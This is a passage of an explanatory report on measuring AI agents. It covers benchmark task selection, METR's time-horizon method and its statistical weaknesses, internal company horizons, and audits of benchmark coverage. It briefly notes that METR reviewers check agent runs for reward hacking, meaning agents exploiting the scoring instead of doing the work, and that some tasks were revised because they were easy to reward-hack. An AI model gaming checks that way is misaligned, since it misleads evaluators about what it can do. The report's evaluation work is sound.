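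This supports filtering out easy tasks, but not keeping only the tasks that agents fail. Nearly all agents fail the Last-Exam tasks, so the results provide little information about what those agents can do. These tasks will become useful once agents start to pass some, but by then the Near-Term tasks may be too easy. Including both tiers keeps a benchmark informative for longer. Snorkel AI also describes plans to replace the public tasks about every six months.

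Even tasks of the right difficulty can't reliably rank models with similar scores if there are too few tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on Agents' Last Exam is three tasks out of 122, or about 2.5 percentage points, while the margin of error on its score is about nine points either way. The operations research benchmarks that leading models have not yet mastered are even smaller (two of them have 18 and 42 problems) and cover few kinds of problem.

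Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, argues that most people write benchmark tasks like prompts, which they design to help the agent succeed. He wants tasks to be adversarial, difficult and legible, with the difficulty coming from the problem itself rather than from an awkward computer environment. Selecting tasks because agents fail them doesn't distinguish between these two sources of difficulty, or between hard tasks and broken ones.

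Selecting the tasks that a model fails concentrates broken tasks. If 50 tasks in a pool of 1,000 are impossible because of mistakes, and a model solves 80% of the others, it fails 190 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones. Broken tasks make up 5% of the pool but 21% of the failures. With a stronger model, that share is even higher, because the model fails fewer of the sound tasks. Human checks therefore matter more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. When experts attempted 96 APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, they found minor problems in 10%, and Mercor then looked for similar problems in the rest.

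### Do agents fail three in four real job tasks?

At launch, the best agents failed 74% of the public tasks on Agents' Last Exam and 76% on APEX-Agents. Neither benchmark is a sample that can be used to estimate how often agents fail at job tasks, so these results don't support the claim in some press coverage that AI agents fail three in four real job tasks.

The tasks in Agents' Last Exam can reasonably be called "real" in origin, because they came from projects that experts had done for their own work. The word fits APEX-Agents less well, because professionals acted out its projects for the benchmark, and 22 of its 33 worlds involve only fictional companies.

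The term "job tasks" is more misleading. The Berkeley team first left out about six in seven US occupations, then aimed to cover every field rather than match how many people work in each. In version 1.1, the physical and life sciences supply 26 of the 122 tasks, while law and education supply two each. The tasks are spread over 55 fields, and about two per field is too few to show how well an agent does in any one of them. The tasks were also chosen partly because agents fail them. People mostly give agents work they expect them to manage, so the set is close to the opposite of what people currently delegate.

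GPT-5.5's average score of about 45% at launch shows that it often completed a substantial part of a task that it failed. Some of these failed attempts may have saved an expert time, and others may have contained one wrong number that made the rest worthless. The scores don't show how many were of each kind.

More accurately, in the first half of 2026, the best agents fully completed about a quarter of the tasks in two deliberately difficult collections of computer work. That result is still informative because experts had completed all the projects in one collection and professionals needed less than two hours for a typical task in the other, although the figure is now out of date.

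Readers could make the opposite mistake with the newer scores and overestimate what agents can do. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, but the benchmark tests only core activities such as analysis and drafting. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers Mercor surveyed said these activities took up 47% of their time, with the rest going to meetings, messages, administration and the like. Even if the benchmark's tasks were a perfect sample of core activities, weighted by hours, 82.4% would correspond to about 39% of working time, before subtracting the time people spend writing the requests and checking the answers.

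## METR's time horizon: what happens when agents solve the longest tasks

A pass rate on a hard benchmark depends on how many very hard tasks its designers included. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead estimates the length of task at which an agent would succeed half the time. This time horizon has no maximum, so in principle it can keep rising as agents improve. But METR can only estimate it from tasks that agents sometimes fail, and in 2026 it had very few tasks that the best agents ever failed.

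METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when agents' abilities were clearly growing fast but agents could not yet reliably do even the work of a remote assistant. METR attributed this to agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they often had the skills for each one. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them, and METR found that the time an expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether an agent would succeed.

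### Timing people, then running the agent

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and is scored automatically. Each must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

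METR first finds out how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking the task for errors.

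Next, METR chooses a scaffold for the model by testing on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

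logit(p) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the length of a task in hours, p is the agent's chance of success, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number a sets the success rate on one-hour tasks, since log₂(1) is zero. The slope b is the amount by which the logit falls each time the length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the logit is zero, so the time horizon is

t = 2^(a/b)

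The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For 80%, the logit is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b).

METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones. To get an interval around the horizon, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and fits the curve to each sample. The interval shows how much the horizon could change with a different selection of tasks of the same kind.

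An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Someone delegating a two-hour task therefore needs to know which of these groups it belongs to.

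### Why the longest tasks matter most

If an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, *a* is about 2.2. The horizon is then about 5 hours if the slope *b* is 0.9 and about 21 hours if it is 0.5.

Short tasks do little to distinguish these slopes. On 15-minute tasks, the agent would succeed about 98% of the time with the steeper slope and 96% with the shallower one, a difference testers could easily miss. On 16-hour tasks, the rates would be 20% and 55%, so ten of these tasks would provide more information about the slope than a hundred short ones.

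But if METR has only those ten tasks at the top of the range, each one has a large effect on the estimated horizon. The next table shows the horizon for an agent that solves 90% of one-hour tasks and some of the ten 16-hour tasks, calculated from a curve that passes exactly through both success rates.

| 16-hour tasks solved, out of 10 | Slope b | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 5.5 hours |
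| 4 | 0.65 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 0.55 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 0.45 | 30 hours |
| 7 | 0.34 | 91 hours |
| 8 | 0.20 | about 1,800 hours |
| 9 | 0 | None |

Between two and five solved tasks, the horizon rises gradually. After that, one more success can double or triple it, and the eighth raises it from about two working weeks to most of a working year. With nine successes, the agent does as well on long tasks as on short ones, so the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. Horizons above 16 hours are extrapolated, since no task in the example takes longer than that.

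The real suite has tasks of many lengths, which makes the fit steadier than this. But once an agent solves most of the long tasks, one broken task or lucky success can still change the estimate more than a real difference in ability.

### A suite that agents outgrew

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. That was enough in early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour. As agents improved, most of the tasks became too easy to show where agents start to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and concludes that much longer ones are needed.

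METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 others, some because their instructions were confusing or they were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The extra long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval had been 4.4 times the estimate, and it fell to 2.3 times. The improvement did not last long, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month:

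| Model | Time horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) | Top of interval compared with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 times |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5 to 66 | 5.5 times |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider above the estimate than below it, as one would expect from the example with ten tasks. The suite has plenty of tasks that could have shown that the agent's horizon was under five hours, but no task takes more than 30 hours, which is less than half the top of the interval.

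The choice of tasks also affects the apparent speed of progress. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 using the old suite, and every 131 days using the new one. These rates correspond to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. The estimates differed mainly because the horizons measured for older models fell while those for newer models rose. For example, the estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR changed its testing software at the same time but found that this made relatively little difference. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

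One attraction of the time horizon is that a designer can't raise an agent's horizon just by adding many easy tasks, as they could with an average score. But the horizon still depends on which kinds of eight-hour task the suite contains, and there are many, which weakens this advantage.

### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. In the example above, a small change in slope, from 0.8 to 0.9, would lower the horizon by about a fifth, from 6.7 hours to 5.4.

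METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would affect its estimates. About 15% of the tasks are public, so models could have seen them in training. Leaving them out made little difference for most models but lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from a few problems in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in which the agent must optimise something. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

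Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also did especially well on other optimisation problems, which suggests that its success was real. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks raise a strong agent's estimated horizon. The standard curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. When METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that would have been a strictly better performance. The horizon for 80% success almost doubled, to more than two hours, as one would expect from an improvement in reliability.

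These failures affect other curves differently, and reasonable alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. One alternative, which gives every agent the same slope, best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit. With a shared slope, weaker models' failures help determine how quickly a strong model's success rate should fall. This makes up for the shortage of tasks that the strong model fails, but only if strong and weak models lose reliability at the same rate.

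Most of these alternatives give estimates within METR's published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, although errors in the task lengths could matter too. A better curve might therefore remove some odd results, but it would not make up for the missing tasks.

### The 16-hour limit and Mythos 5

By April, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could write enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. Agents had already done some well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. The results were imperfect,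 but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Sixteen hours was the suite's test ceiling, so an agent with an estimated horizon of 20 hours might really have a horizon of 15 or 80, and the ranking of two agents above 16 hours would mean little. It was still reasonable to conclude that such agents were very good at the kind of task in the suite.

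A month later, METR ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do rather than estimate its time horizon. METR (2026) reports that Mythos 5 generally outperformed the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It also made mistakes, including misreading subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

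The 38 tasks could not set an upper bound on the agent's capabilities. To set one, testers need tasks that are easier than the work they are worried about but that the agent still fails consistently. If an agent can't complete a three-day research project after several fair attempts, it probably can't run a three-week one. Completing the three-day project wouldn't show whether it could run the longer one, and neither would occasional failures, especially when better instructions might prevent them.

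METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks that were ready for use. This is slow, partly because timing three people on a task that takes a working week requires about 120 hours of work, and some of them may not finish. The designers also have to make sure that the task is possible, that the scoring program recognises different good solutions, and that agents can't exploit it. If the best agents' horizons double every few months, the task may be too easy soon after it is ready.

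### The November update

METR released its next large update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence about public models' ability to speed up AI research. They warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". MIT Technology Review covered the results the same day, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that article.

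METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Using estimates made much longer tasks practical, because METR did not have to wait for several people to finish each one. But the top of the scale now depends mainly on judgments of how long the work would take.

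The best agents are now well beyond the old 16-hour limit. Faisal cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported in 2025, it would grow only 3.3-fold a year.

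These figures fit reasonably well with the earlier ones. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February, a doubling every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours, a working week, in a little over six months. This check is loose because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain. The new doubling time is about three weeks shorter than January's estimate of 131 days, but that is not good evidence that progress has sped up, because January's change of tasks alone shortened the estimate by 34 days.

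Even a large error in the human times would not erase the growth in horizons. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true lengths, an agent with a measured horizon of 40 hours would have a real one of about 20 hours. That difference is one doubling, so agents would reach a real horizon of 40 hours about four months later than the chart shows. The horizon on a given date is therefore less certain than the finding that horizons are growing quickly on this kind of task.

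### Tasks that need judgment

The original suite included only tasks whose results a program could check, which may have made it especially favourable to recent models. AI companies have improved their models in coding and maths through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As Newsroom America explains, this method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. The suite therefore consisted of the kind of work that is easiest to train models on, and progress on it might not carry over to other work.

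METR included tasks from AI research that depend on judgment. One was to design a new evaluation of AI models that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of the AI-designed ones useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation task is one of the closest things METR has to a test of delegation. The researchers who scored the proposals do this work themselves, and they judged whether they would use the result. Epoch AI's staff similarly judged whether they would accept an agent's work from an employee. A time horizon doesn't directly measure whether people would use or accept an agent's work. An agent may succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person a working week and still fail to produce a short research proposal that anyone wants.

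However, models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This seems to contradict the finding that none of the proposals was useful, but both could be true if the bar is lower than the standard for work METR would use. In that case, models may have come close to producing useful proposals, and counting the useful ones would not show how much they had improved.

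There are too few judgment tasks to measure how fast this improvement is. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The outcome is often a rating on a scale with a few steps, so progress can't be expressed as a doubling time, as it can with the time horizon. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was necessary.

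### Much shorter horizons inside AI companies

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. According to Faisal, Naam's internal horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

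The size of this gap is uncertain because the horizons Naam used were extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. A different way of converting the scores into hours could make the gap considerably smaller or larger.

Time horizons are also comparable only at the same success rate. Comparing 16 minutes at OpenAI with a working week for GPT-6 Astra would be misleading, because a horizon at 80% success is much shorter than one at 50%. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated a little over one hour at 80% and 12 hours at 50%. Naam's comparison uses 80% for both.

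Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If no one can complete 15% of employees' requests, an agent has to succeed on about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, whereas employees may ask for things without knowing whether they are possible.

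Still, a real difference would not be surprising. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result rather than a program scoring it. Its study of SWE-bench repairs found a similar drop when maintainers judged the code. Naam's comparison is decent evidence that a long horizon on METR's suite does not carry over directly to work inside AI companies, but weak evidence of how much shorter the horizon is there.

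### What METR does when tests are not enough

METR often evaluates models to find out whether they could automate AI research, which could make AI progress much faster. If METR can't rule this out using its hardest tasks, it looks for other evidence. For Mythos 5, it considered how capable earlier models were and how quickly they had improved. Mythos 5's test results were consistent with it being roughly on that trend, and Anthropic shared a small amount of information that also supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development for leading projects lasting several weeks.

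This argument is weaker than a test the model clearly fails. A trend can show what to expect from the next model, but the evaluation is partly meant to detect a model that is well above the trend. The tests could have missed such a jump because they couldn't put an upper bound on the model's ability. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

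METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 relied more on Anthropic. METR (2026) reports that the main evidence was the model's strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. A speedrun measures how much faster an agent can make a program, so it can separate two strong agents even if both succeed. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

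METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it examined how much AI is already speeding up the company's research. This speedup is closer to an outcome outside the benchmark, since a company can become faster only if its staff find ways to use the agents. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

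Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say when this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Internal evidence can show things that a test suite can't, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about it, whereas they could run the agent on a public task themselves.

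METR is also testing a method that doesn't need tasks beyond the agents' abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

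The comparison still works if both models could do much of the task alone, because it measures how quickly people reach a given result. Random assignment makes it less likely that the people with the newer model were better programmers. But the pilot measured collaboration rather than delegation, and it compared two models rather than AI use with no AI use. It also used a single task, whose result a computer can easily measure.

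## Whether human working time measures difficulty for an agent

METR can express an agent's ability in hours only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. This pattern has exceptions in both directions. An agent can quickly find a fact in a text that a person would need days to read. Conversely, Epoch AI gives the older example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds and on which the best agents at the time scored a little over 40%. Such exceptions matter little if the pattern holds on average, but how well it holds varies greatly between kinds of work.

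### Estimating difficulty from the results

Working out how hard a task is for agents, without looking at human time, requires item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, from nothing but the right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, the chance p that an agent solves a task depends only on the difference between two numbers:

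logit(p) = ability − difficulty

If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent has an even chance of solving the task. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty, and an agent that solves such tasks gets a high ability. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until they fit the results as well as possible.

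The units of the ability score have no meaning outside the test. The same is true of Epoch AI's combined index, which uses a similar method. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by converting ability into hours of human working time, but the conversion works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's equation requires difficulty to rise by the same amount each time human working time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve, which stayed close to METR's straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for agents than a two-minute one.

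Equal multiples of time therefore do not represent equal gains in ability. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two look the same on METR's chart.

This mostly changes estimates of past progress, because the agents with horizons in the flat stretch are from GPT-4's generation, and the straight and bent curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents. Letting difficulty differ from human time moved the estimates for some agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside their published intervals, which METR (2026) had thought unlikely in March.

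Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual agents the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

They recommend publishing two plots with any time horizon. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty for agents against its human time, with a fitted curve. Human time is a good predictor of difficulty if the curve is steep compared with the scatter around it. The second plot has a line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing how the predicted success rate rose from one agent to the next. Widely separated lines mean that task length affects the success rate. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together because the fitted curve is flat between those lengths.

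Agents' success rates vary widely between tasks that take humans about the same time, even where success falls steeply as human time increases. Each agent attempted each task several times, and in 83% of agent-task pairs it either succeeded every time or failed every time. If human time alone determined an agent's chances, only about 60% of pairs would have had such consistent results. Something other than length therefore often decides whether an agent can do a task. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that, because tasks of the same length differ so much, METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long.

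When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the agents' abilities and plotted them over METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, and the match was closer than with Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

### How wrong the human times could be

Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given, but METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Even the measured times often come from only a few people.

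ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these uncertainties matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from 29 November. Including them widened the intervals around agents' horizons by 14%. That figure covers random errors, which partly cancel out across tasks. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

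METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires have never seen the project before, whereas an employee doing the same work would know the code. A two-hour task in the suite is better understood as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

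The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is expected if the errors are similar for short and long tasks, because such errors would move the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

Errors that grow with task length would change the slope. One could arise because METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the people who timed the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the 15-minute ones. The slower workers would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. The rise from a 15-minute horizon to an eight-hour one would then be six doublings instead of five over the same period, so the true doubling time would be a sixth shorter than the published one. Checking this would require data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to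 provide.

### Fourteen tasks on public topics

A different objection, raised by the blogger shash42 in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), is that AI companies could raise their agents' horizons without making the agents better at long tasks in general. The best agents' horizons rose from one hour to four in 2025, and the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The task descriptions are public, and most of these 14 are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could buy training data on these topics, and one or two more successes would noticeably raise its agent's horizon. It might buy the data without thinking about METR, because it wants to sell agents that are good at programming.

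A handful of tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take people two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity tasks, and shash42 suspects Anthropic was avoiding that subject for safety reasons.

The post also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's equation, since shash42 could reproduce it from each agent's overall score without knowing which tasks the agent had solved. A METR employee replied that other curves, including a deliberately crude one, give the same trend. The employee thinks the trend arises because each doubling of task length covers roughly the same number of tasks and agents' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

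This reply answers the complaint about the equation, but it also shows how much the estimates depend on human working time. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 70%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. The modest improvement in raw scores becomes a doubling only after conversion into hours of human work.

The worry about targeted training remains despite these replies. One of the original study's authors agreed in the comments that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people read too much into the chart. METR has since added many long tasks, but the suite still concentrates on subjects that AI companies work on hardest. The simple form of item response theory can't correct for this because it assumes that a task is equally difficult for every agent. If one company trains on cybersecurity contests,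 those contests become easier for its agents alone, and the analysis counts this as higher general ability.

### Freelance projects

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length, so human time did not predict failure. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that is quick for a skilled person but that agents cannot do. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

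A time horizon calculated from such results would make no sense. Suppose an agent completes 12% of three-hour projects and 20% of 45-hour projects. Under METR's equation, its predicted success rate would reach 50% on projects of about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work, and would be lower on all shorter projects. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time-horizon analysis does not work on the index and continues to report the automation rate.

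The exact slope is uncertain, since the three newest models completed only 73 projects between them. Combining many fields could also hide a relationship within each one. If agents fail almost all music transcriptions, which are short, and often succeed at web apps, which are long, then longer projects will look easier overall, even if long web apps are harder than short ones. The Center for AI Safety has not published the results by field, and with so few successes, a breakdown would not show much.

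### Other fields and office work

In a 2025 study of other domains, METR reported that time horizons also grew exponentially there but differed in absolute length. It expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found only a low correlation between human time and agents' success in video understanding, and that it doubted a time horizon was a sound measure there. An agent can easily need the same skill to answer a question about a two-minute clip as about a two-hour film.

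The largest test outside software is the MIT project in which workers rate AI's answers. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues report more than 60,000 ratings of 41 models on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. An answer counts as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The logit of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, compared with 1.08 when the same equation is fitted to METR's data.

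The next table shows what these slopes imply for a model that succeeds 60% of the time at some task length.

| | METR's tasks | Text-based job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit for a tenfold increase in length | −1.08 | −0.27 |
| Success rate on tasks ten times as long | 34% | 53% |
| How much shorter tasks must be for 80% success | 8 times | about 4,300 times |
| Gain in success rate when the horizon doubles | about 8 points | about 2 points |

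Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates. The last row explains this result. When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, small improvements produce short doubling times. Each doubling corresponded to a rise of only about two percentage points in success rates, or 8 to 10 points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

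The difference between software and other work does not explain the gap between the two slopes. Even among computer and mathematical occupations, the slope in the MIT data is only −0.29. In about half of the 22 job families, including legal work and health care, the slope can't be distinguished from zero.

Mertens and colleagues consider several other explanations. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes its slope (−0.99). Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks are more deterministic, like finding a subtle bug, whereas many office tasks have a wide range of acceptable answers.

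The design of the MIT survey may also have flattened the curve. Each prompt contained all the information needed for the task, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or using software. A report may take a person a week because of the research and meetings behind it, but here the prompt already supplied the information they would have produced. Inconsistent ratings would flatten the curve further. If workers gave the wrong verdict a fifth of the time, true success rates of 90% and 10% would appear as 74% and 26%. The true relationship for whole office projects could therefore be steeper than −0.27, though results from the Remote Labor Index, where agents can use files and software, don't suggest that it is.

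### Where hours are a useful unit

Human time best predicts difficulty for an agent when a task takes long because it has many steps that depend on one another, so that one early mistake can spoil the result. METR selects for such tasks by excluding work that people could split into independent pieces. Much ordinary work takes long for other reasons, such as how fast an illustrator can draw or how many pages a clerk can read in a day, and these two limits don't apply to an agent.

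A time horizon is therefore most meaningful for software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Among these, the evidence is best for tasks that take people between about half an hour and 30 hours, the upper limit of METR's earlier suite. A manager delegating a debugging job of a few hours can use the horizon as a first guess, then adjust it for how familiar and how messy the job is. For a mixed set of design projects or office documents, success rates for each kind of task are more useful than a time horizon.

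Beyond 30 hours, the relationship may hold or flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks based on a straight line would not detect this flattening. If agents found month-long tasks hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small improvement could raise their horizons from a week to a month. METR could look for flattening by drawing the two diagnostic plots for the longer tasks it added in November. But most of the human times for those tasks are estimates, so an apparent flat stretch might also come from experts misjudging how long the work takes.

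## How finished benchmarks are audited

The diagnostic plots for time horizons test one assumption behind one measure. Other researchers have audited whole benchmarks, mostly ones they did not build, and four of their audits work well in sequence. A checker can start by identifying which kinds of work the tasks cover, using only the task descriptions. The checker can then compare the tests with what each task requires, look for ways to pass without doing the work, and examine the evidence for the published claims.

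### Which occupations the tasks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto O\*NET's list of US occupations. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but many are close variations on one another. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled from the larger benchmarks until new tasks stopped adding new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks.

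GPT-5 read each task and picked every matching category from two lists. One list has O\*NET's 23 job families, such as management or legal work, divided into occupations and their duties. The other has 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmark examples, although only 7.6% of US workers have jobs in those fields. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7% and law for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering work and 70% of legal work is digital, so a lack of computer work doesn't explain these gaps. They think benchmark designers prefer programming tasks because they are easy to describe and check. The examples also cover skills unevenly, and very few involve dealing with other people.

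Coverage is the share of categories that a benchmark's tasks touch. The published percentages correspond to these whole numbers:

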